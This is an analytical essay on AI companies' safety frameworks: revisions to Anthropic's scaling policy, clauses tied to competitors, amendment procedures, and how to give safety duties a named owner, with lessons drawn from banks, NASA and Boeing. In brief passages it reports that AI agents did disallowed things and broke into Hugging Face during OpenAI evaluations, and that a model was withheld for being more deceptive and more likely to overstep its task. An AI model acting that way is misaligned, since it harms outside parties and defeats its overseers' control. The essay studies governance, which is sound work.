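Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the whole document. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stopping if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The 2023 version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), said the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0 dropped that language.

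The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do by itself. The industry-wide recommendations are demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, once AI can automate research, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal their models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans are more modest: it will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and, once AI is speeding up research dramatically, log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble.

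Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the loss of its commitment to pause. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, which are public but not "hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose anyway, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board.

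Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards without lowering any it already had. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors had none. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place where the strict ones would have before.

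### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. In the five-team example in the previous section, a team that did the work alone lost out, but the company gained. Anthropic goes further, claiming that a careful developer that stops alone could leave everybody less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

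Some made-up numbers help in examining this. Suppose four careless developers each add 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and a careful fifth adds 1, for a total of 13. If the careful one stops, the total falls to 12. But suppose its research and example had been lowering each rival's share by half a point. Without them the rivals add 3.5 points each, and the total rises to 14. Stopping backfires when

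(n − 1)s > r

where n is the number of developers, s is how much the careful company reduces each rival's risk, and r is the risk it adds itself. If s were 0.2 instead of 0.5, stopping would help.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a company can strongly influence its competitors' practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This influence is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, but Amodei concedes that leading also speeds the field up, which offsets some of the benefit. The risk a company adds also depends on how capable its models are. A careful company with the most capable model may add more risk than a careless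 one that is two years behind.

The length of the pause also matters, because a company that stopped for two months would keep nearly all the researchers and influence it would lose by shutting down for good. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, which could have helped to solve the problem by prompting others to act.

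In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause. It conceded that a company could more easily pause alone, but that doing so would mostly hand the lead to others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company wanted several well-funded developers to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. That same week OpenAI argued that governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Williams and Freund argue that a company which believes only collective action will work should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had by early 2026.

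### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Anthropic's old policy also gave everyone involved an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have brought very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

This would matter less if the tests gave clear answers. According to Anthropic, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Stronger models are available before longer laboratory studies produce results. For biology, the company put the ASL-3 safeguards in place without being sure they were necessary, so it did not give in to the incentive in that case. But those safeguards were feasible, whereas Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest of the report's security levels as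 "currently not possible".

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not simply avoided the work, but it removed the obligation while it was becoming less confident that its models were below the original threshold.

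Under the new policy, crossing a threshold places less of a burden on the organisation. That should make its declarations more honest, but each declaration also leads to less action.

### Karnofsky and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had argued for it for about a year and sees it as correcting a design fault. He thinks the policy was meant to make companies build safeguards urgently, to try out rules that might become law, and to create agreement about the risks, and that a long voluntary pause was never a core aim. He accepts that binding commitments protect a company from talking itself into whatever suits it, but says they can also tie it to poor priorities, because it has to choose them before it knows enough. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

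Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly instead of quietly breaking the rule later. The complaint is that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, who recalls its employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, had told a sceptic that the policy's conditions for pausing were "very clear". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that the company used its commitments' apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones.

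Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes parts of this but concedes that much of the 2023 text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far firmer than the company later treated them. Thomas calls this poor judgement, but still considers version 3.0 a better policy because precise thresholds chosen years in advance had led to bad priorities.

The two sides disagree less on the substance than their tone suggests. Habryka also calls the old policy unworkable, but they disagree about the consequences of breaking it. Mowshowitz notes that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitment, and objects when Karnofsky treats that anger as another reason to avoid hard commitments. The objection is strong, because if companies respond to criticism of broken promises by making vaguer ones, critics will have less and less to hold them to.

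Others worried about the loss of a clear stopping point. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without one, the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Williams and Freund were somewhat negative at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could keep the pause and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why, and they prefer the last option. They had doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, so they felt they were losing less than other critics did. They like the Risk Reports and the Roadmap but note that the company still largely evaluates itself. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

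The openness has had some effect. Under the old policy there would have been no Risk Report to criticise. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the first report's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Mowshowitz also promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The closest case so far is the training delay of November 2026, which no clause required. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The cost is hard to judge. Anthropic had just listed on the stock exchange, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its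 next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 7% on the news. The delay supports Karnofsky's position, since it shows that a company can slow down without a binding rule. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if its managers wanted to go ahead.

### Five versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, requires Anthropic to say so if it redacts part of a Risk Report, but it also narrows internal access to the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200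 employees.

Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of progress, and in version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that this means the pace of improvement in AI itself, not the productivity of researchers. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that progress must also be twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI made a significant contribution. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace and AI tools brought it back to where it was, the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it.

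The distinction is defensible, and Anthropic explains it in the changelog, but the timing was awkward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after the new wording took effect. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. With a result that close, the exact wording of the rule could decide whether the threshold was crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers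 can't judge for themselves.

In a stock-market filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be about to declare the threshold met. The filing also raised the possibility of rewriting the policy, according to a briefing by Ghosts in the Machine (2026), an AI news site. On 10 November the company wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This gives some support to the view that companies are more honest about declaring a threshold met when doing so commits them to less. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company said that it was still "evaluating the implications".

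Some of those implications depend on a gap in the text. Several duties, including outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply once a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. But the threshold concerns the pace of progress across many models, so the definition does not make clear which model has crossed it. Anthropic has said that the threshold is met but that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet it.

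Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026, but more changes are likely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a plan for policy proposals on the speed of development. Amodei has also announced a trial rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help improve later models. He proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry. As in February, what Anthropic does alone is separate from what it recommends to everyone, but now each has the advantage of a specific waiting period.

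### Escape clauses tied to competitors

Anthropic's exception for the behaviour of rivals grew with each major version of its policy. Williams and Freund trace it to a narrow 2023 clause about an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The condition in version 2.0 was much easier to meet. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

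Version 3.0 made the main rule depend partly on what rivals do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay anything. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

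OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a clause closer to Anthropic's version 2.0. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. This clause is easier to check than one that applies when a rival is "about to" pass a threshold, because a release is public, while the belief that a rival is close may be mainly speculation by its competitors.

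Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has a looser condition. The company says its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. It names no event that would release it and accepts no duty to announce a change of course. Meta's framework of the same month includes a comparison with other models in its definition of risk. A model is in the most serious category only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the listed catastrophes. If a rival's model already makes the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model falls outside that category and the company doesn't need an exception.

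Under all these clauses, one careless release can lower the standard for everybody, because each company may relax its safeguards to just above the level of its least careful competitor. A better clause would require the company to name the competing model, publish the evidence, and relax only the safeguard that the competitor lacks. The exception should also lapse after a fixed time, say 90 days, unless the company justifies it again. Otherwise the competitor may repair its safeguards while everyone else keeps the weaker ones.

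### A procedure for changing the commitment

A company has to be able to change its commitments, and to tighten them quickly. OpenAI's stricter rules of August 2026 would have done less good if they had been delayed by a month. An amendment procedure should therefore slow down only the changes that loosen a rule. A change loosens a rule if the new text allows something that would have broken the old one. By this definition, the six-month interval, the footnote on insiders and the July 2026 clarification were all loosenings, however good the reasons for them.

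Changes of that kind need advance notice. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may publish a new text on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. A thirty-day notice period would not have delayed the February rewrite much, since Thomas says drafts had been widely visible to staff for at least three months and discussion of something like it went back to January 2025.

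The company should publish its reasons with the notice and state what the old rule would have required of it in the coming months. Anthropic explained the main changes in version 3.0 at length, but Williams and Freund noticed that it had dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

A marked-up text makes such omissions easier to find. In May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions included a marked-up text for each small revision from version 2.2 onwards, but none for version 3.0, the largest change. A marked-up text may be unreadable after a complete rewrite, but the company can instead publish a table of every old commitment, showing whether it was kept, changed or dropped.

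Whoever approves a change to the commitment should not gain from it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Executives and directors who own shares may profit from an earlier release. It would be safer to give the final say on loosening the commitment to people who hold no shares and whose bonuses do not depend on launches.

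The last rule is that no change applies to a case already under way. A case opens when the company begins testing a model against a threshold, or says it can no longer confidently rule out that the model has crossed it. The case closes when the company has published its finding and done what the policy required when the case opened. The company can still amend the policy while a case is open, but the new wording covers only later models. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to judge any model it was already testing in July 2026 by version 3.3. The rule would also have settled whether a rewrite would change what the company had to do about a threshold it had just met, which the November filing left open.

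Sometimes the existing rule will be wrong for a particular model. Someone with the authority to do so can then grant a waiver, a recorded decision to go ahead even though a condition is unmet. The waiver includes that person's name and covers only that model, so the rule still applies to the next one.

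## Naming an owner and deciding where that person reports

A company can't issue waivers until it has decided who may grant them. Most other safety duties also eventually require someone to act, whether by stopping a run, chasing a late result or giving the board unwelcome news. Many companies leave these tasks to whoever is available, which works reasonably well until something unfamiliar happens.

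### A warning without an owner

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, doing things the company had disallowed. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about related activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the on-call staff traced the cause and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team closed the gaps it knew about, and the evaluations resumed. On 20 July the company worked out that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

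OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the significance of what the team saw in May was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that same May, does describe a plan for AI safety incidents, with steps for judging how serious an event is and notifying the right teams. But the plan starts only when someone treats what they have seen as a possible incident. The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July each had part of the picture, and nobody seems to have been responsible for putting the parts together.

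This looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI conceded in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, though its technical report, as quoted by Axios, used "could have". An owner might well have misjudged the May sighting too. But the same person would also have heard about the June alert and the July outage, and would have found three odd events harder to explain away than one.

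OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It already has a default for the most serious alerts, under which staff no longer need to prove that something is wrong before they stop the work. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

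A rule to pause work after every alert can be right even if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a pause takes 10 hours, one alert in 20 is real, and ignoring a real one loses 1,000 hours. Pausing for all 20 takes 200 hours and saves 1,000. But 19 of the pauses will look like a waste, and people who had to defend each one separately would probably give up before the real alert came. The rule still doesn't settle who is responsible for pausing, because three teams get the alert and any of them may expect another to act.

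### What an owner needs besides a name

The first step is to write a mandate that sets out what the owner must get done and what they may decide alone. This is best done before any dispute over a release, because people who disagree about a release will usually also disagree about whose decision it is.

The owner also needs to receive test results, incident reports and launch dates without having to ask for them. A right to request documents is not enough, because people can only request what they suspect exists. The leaders of OpenAI's July response could presumably have asked any team what it had noticed in May, but they had no particular reason to.

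It is harder to settle whether the owner should be able to stop a release or only advise against it. A chief executive has to weigh safety against money, staff and the company's survival, and one can fairly argue that a single person should answer for all of these. An owner with a veto takes the blame for false alarms and gets little credit for successful launches, so the veto may make that person too cautious. Product teams may then tell the owner less. But advice is easiest to ignore just before a launch, when the executive has customers and investors waiting.

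Letting the owner stop work temporarily avoids some of these problems. The halt could last ten days, for example, unless the board or one named executive lifted it sooner and gave written reasons. The company would then have to discuss the owner's objection before the launch, even if it decided to go ahead.

The owner of a safety commitment needs to be able to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Otherwise, when the two disagree, the directors hear only the chief executive's side. A regular meeting between the owner and a board committee, with no other managers present, is better than an emergency right of appeal, because using that right openly challenges the chief executive and most people will put it off.

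The owner needs a deputy because evaluations continue when the owner is ill, on leave or gone. In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). A company can take months to fill a job like that, and somebody has to hold the authority in the meantime.

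Finally, the people the owner checks should not be able to dismiss the owner. Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost that job in the mid-2000s. In 2009, after the bank had nearly collapsed, he told a parliamentary committee that the chief executive had fired him for warning that it was selling too aggressively. The chief executive rejected this, and an inquiry that the bank commissioned from the accountants KPMG had also rejected it. Whoever was right, risk officers at other banks could conclude that raising a similar warning might get them dismissed.

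*Corporate governance principles for banks* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2015) recommends that a bank remove its chief risk officer only with the board's prior approval, generally disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. European data protection law gives stronger protection to the officers who check how organisations handle personal data. Their employer may not dismiss or penalise them for doing their job, and they report directly to the highest level of management. Their role is mostly advisory, so the law does not give them a veto.

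### The posts at three AI companies

Anthropic has come closest to naming a single owner. It promised to create the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in its first policy, as Williams and Freund note, and has had one since. Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, sees that the work gets enough resources, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

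At OpenAI, a committee rather than a single owner reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. This committee, the Safety Advisory Group, is made up of senior staff from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision. Leadership may also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" by delaying its recommendation.

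| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One member of staff | A group whose chair has the last word within it |
| Power over a release | Approves it together with the chief executive | Recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Decides alone | How to interpret the policy | Whether the framework covers a model, if that is unclear |
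| Board's part | Hears of decisions promptly; must approve if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | A committee oversees; the board may reverse a decision |
| Deputy | None specified | Other members remain if one leaves |
| Security of tenure | None specified | One-year terms, which leadership may renew |

On paper the Anthropic officer has much more power, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve, the officer has a veto, but nothing in the policy prevents the chief executive from replacing an officer who uses it. The complaint rules are better designed. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not report to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also promises the board quarterly updates on these reports, including those it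 could not substantiate.

Both people who had served as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer by late 2024 also had another large job. In October that year the post passed from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, both of them co-founders. The Basel principles would rule out holding two jobs like this at a bank, since they bar a chief risk officer from holding any other senior management post or being responsible for business that earns revenue. A co-founder in the role is difficult to sideline, understands the models and can get a meeting. But somebody who leads research at an AI company also wants the next model to succeed, and the officer has to weigh that against the policy without much help. When Kaplan took over, Anthropic was also recruiting a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work, who would be close to a deputy.

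OpenAI's arrangement has changed in small ways since the first version of its framework. Under OpenAI (2023), leadership appointed the advisory group in consultation with the board, and a monthly risk report was to go to the group, leadership and the board. Directors were to receive the relevant documents without having to ask. In the 2025 text, leadership appoints the members, with no mention of consulting the board, and there is no monthly report. The board's committee still has "visibility into processes" and can require reports. Each change makes the directors a little more dependent on knowing what to ask for, though the edits may have been meant only to tidy the text.

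A company whose safety group only advises can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, attributed the decision to weak results in alignment testing, where the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that no private company should make it alone. The decision came two months after the Hugging Face breach became public, while regulators and journalists were watching the company closely. The board's committee oversaw the company's review of the breach, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*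 (2026). The episode is weak evidence of how much influence the advisory group would have in a year with less scrutiny and a rival about to launch.

Google DeepMind divides the work among several councils. Under its February 2025 framework, when one of Google's models reaches an alert threshold, the response plan needs approval from bodies "such as" DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council. This gives the councils a stronger power than OpenAI's group has. But the wording doesn't specify which council must approve a given plan, and a council that thinks another is handling it may not look at it closely.

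### Evidence that assigning responsibility works

Nobody has tested whether AI companies with a named owner keep more of their promises. The best evidence from other fields is about diversity programmes, which resemble voluntary safety commitments in that companies announce both publicly, most managers say they support them, and line managers have more urgent things to do.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tracked 708 American workplaces, using the workforce figures they reported to the government between 1971 and 2002 and a survey of when each adopted various programmes. It tested whether white women, black women and black men gained a larger share of management jobs after a programme began.

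Diversity programmes that tried to change managers' attitudes, through training or by including diversity in their appraisals, had the least effect. Mentoring and networking schemes, which aimed to reduce isolation, had modest effects. The broadest gains came from making someone responsible, through a plan with goals, a committee or full-time staff. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%. Full-time diversity staff raised the odds by 10 to 15% for each group.

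A 19% rise in the odds means a slightly smaller rise in the share of jobs held. If white women held 20% of management jobs, it would bring them to about 23%, which is still a respectable effect for a committee. Training and mentoring also worked better at workplaces that had made someone responsible, which suggests that an owner helps partly because other measures need someone to follow them up.

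For women, the committees did better than the full-time staff. This is some evidence against the idea that a duty needs one named person, and against Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that two people shouldn't be responsible for the same task. A likely explanation is that committee members came from different departments and could change things there, whereas a specialist in the personnel office could only ask for changes. An owner who chairs a small committee of people with authority in their own teams might have the advantages of both.

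The comparison has limits. The workplaces chose their own programmes, and one that appointed a committee may also have had a new chief executive who cared about the subject. Following the same workplace over time accounts for its permanent features but not for a change like that. Managers also had to remember, sometimes decades later, when a programme had begun. Finally, managers are easy to count, whereas an AI company can appoint an owner, hold all the meetings and still not know whether its evaluations would catch a dangerous model.

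British banking has tried the same idea, backed by law. After the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded in *Changing banking for good* that senior bankers had escaped blame because no one could show who was responsible for what. Executives knew that nobody would punish them for things they had not seen, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". If they couldn't plead ignorance, they argued that everyone had taken part in the decision, a claim the commission called the *Murder on the Orient Express* defence.

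The UK's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each bank keeps a map showing how these fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are visible. Regulators approve the appointments. When a bank breaks a rule, they can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In October 2015 the government announced that it was dropping an earlier version, under which managers would have had to prove that they had taken such steps.

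The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, published an evaluation in December 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving how individuals behaved, but they may have answered favourably because they were telling their regulator whether its rules worked. There is no good comparison group, because the regime covered all the banks at once and followed several years of other reforms.

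Few cases have ended in a penalty. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 one of them fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, about £82,000. Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to check that a supplier was ready for a move to new computer systems, and the move locked many customers out of their accounts. The small number of fines could mean that managers are taking more care, or that the threat is weak. The regime also places a burden on firms, which the government announced in July 2025 that it wanted to halve.

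The map seems the easiest part for an AI company to copy, because it needs no regulator. It would name a person responsible for each promise in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's legal framework is far from this. The EU's code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility for managing risk, but OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail. A company can be fined, but it can't feel personally responsible for a late test as an employee could. The legal framework also lists six posts or groups, besides the executive leadership, that may propose changes to it, and puts the legal department in charge of the process.

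### Rank and reporting lines in banks

Most large banks had a risk officer before the 2007–2008 crisis, and many still lost enormous sums. Two studies of American banks examined whether the officer's position made a difference.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk controls at more than 70 bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was an executive, was among its best-paid people, and was paid well relative to the chief executive. The index also included how often the board's risk committee met and how much experience its members had. Pay is difficult to fake, which makes it a reasonable measure of influence even if it seems crude. If a bank pays its risk officer a tenth of what it pays its head of trading, that is some evidence that the risk officer has less influence.

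Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk (the size of losses on the very worst days) during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. The usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly made no difference, and some were associated with worse results. One explanation is that boards that served shareholders well before 2007 encouraged risks that were then profitable. If so, reporting to the board helps only when the board wants to hear about risk.

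Neither study can rule out that cautious banks simply choose strong risk officers, in which case promoting the officer at a reckless bank would change little. The reporting-line result also comes from a single crisis and from the smaller set of banks for which the researchers could find that information. Share price is an imperfect measure of safety, because a bank can protect its shareholders while harming other people. Still, the two studies used different measures and their results agree in direction. The mechanism is plausible too, since a risk officer who reports to the chief executive has to persuade the person whose plan is in question.

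For AI companies, this suggests asking about the owner's pay and rank as well as their title. None of the three companies' frameworks covers what the owner earns or whether bonuses depend on launches.

### Central teams and embedded staff

An owner can't run every test alone, so the company also has to decide where to place the rest of its safety staff. They can form a central team with its own head, separate from the teams that build and sell the product, or they can be embedded in the product teams and report to those teams' managers.

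The main argument for a central team is independence, because its members report to someone who doesn't miss a target when a release is delayed. The team can also apply one standard to every model and see several defences at once, which the separate departments in Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry could not. It makes better use of scarce specialists too, since a company with four experts in biological weapons can't usefully divide them among nine product teams.

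The drawback of a central team is its distance from the engineers. It often hears of a design choice after they have built it, when changing it is expensive. Everyone else may also stop thinking about safety because the team exists, like the product manager quoted earlier who trusted that colleagues had already approved the launch.

Embedded staff hear about problems early, often in informal conversation, and can fix many of them without a meeting. Engineers are more willing to listen to a colleague who helps with the work than to a department that sends forms. But the embedded person's pay and next promotion depend on a manager who wants to ship. Even someone who resists that pressure hears the team's reasons every day, and after a year or two may find most of them convincing.

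NASA's experience with the space shuttle is probably the most thorough case for independence. *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers tried three times during the flight to get pictures of the damage but failed because managers did not think the foam was a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for much of its money and was in no position to challenge it.

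The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide, rather than advise, on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a part outside its specification would therefore need approval from someone with nothing to gain from the flight.

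By early 2005, NASA had created such an authority under its chief engineer, who gave selected specialists the final say on requirements in their fields. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that April, soon moved the authority into the engineering departments of the agency's research and flight centres. The engineers now worked alongside the programmes but reported up a separate line, and any dispute left unresolved between the two lines went to the administrator.

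That reporting line was seriously tested in June 2006. Before the second flight after the accident, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching because foam might still come off one part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the danger was mostly to the vehicle, since the crew could wait on the space station for rescue, and that a long delay would put pressure on later flights. The two officials accepted this and did not appeal. The shuttle flew on 4 July and returned safely.

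Independence gave the owners a hearing but left the decision with the head of the agency. He kept to the schedule, which one can read as a failure of independence, but their objection had reached him before the launch, with names attached, and he had to answer it publicly. In 2003 the engineers' worry had never got that far.

The later safety record is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing another crew, but it had lost only two crews in the 113 flights up to and including *Columbia*'s last. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three even with no improvement.

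Boeing made a similar change after two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Its engineers had reported mainly to the managers of individual aircraft programmes and business units, who were responsible for cost and delivery dates. In September 2019 the company announced that the engineers would instead report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also set up a safety organisation with a reporting line to a new board committee. The engineers stayed on their programmes, so, as at NASA, they worked alongside the product team but did not report to its managers.

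In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The accident is a poor test of the engineers' new reporting line, since the fault lay in the factory rather than the design. But it does show that the reform left out the mechanics and inspectors on the production line.

Better evidence comes from a February 2024 report by an expert panel that the American aviation regulator convened. The panel examined the Boeing employees who check the company's aircraft on the regulator's behalf. It concluded that reorganising their management had made it harder for others to interfere with them or retaliate against them, but that managers could still do so through decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs. It also found that senior management and the rest of the organisation saw the company's safety culture differently.

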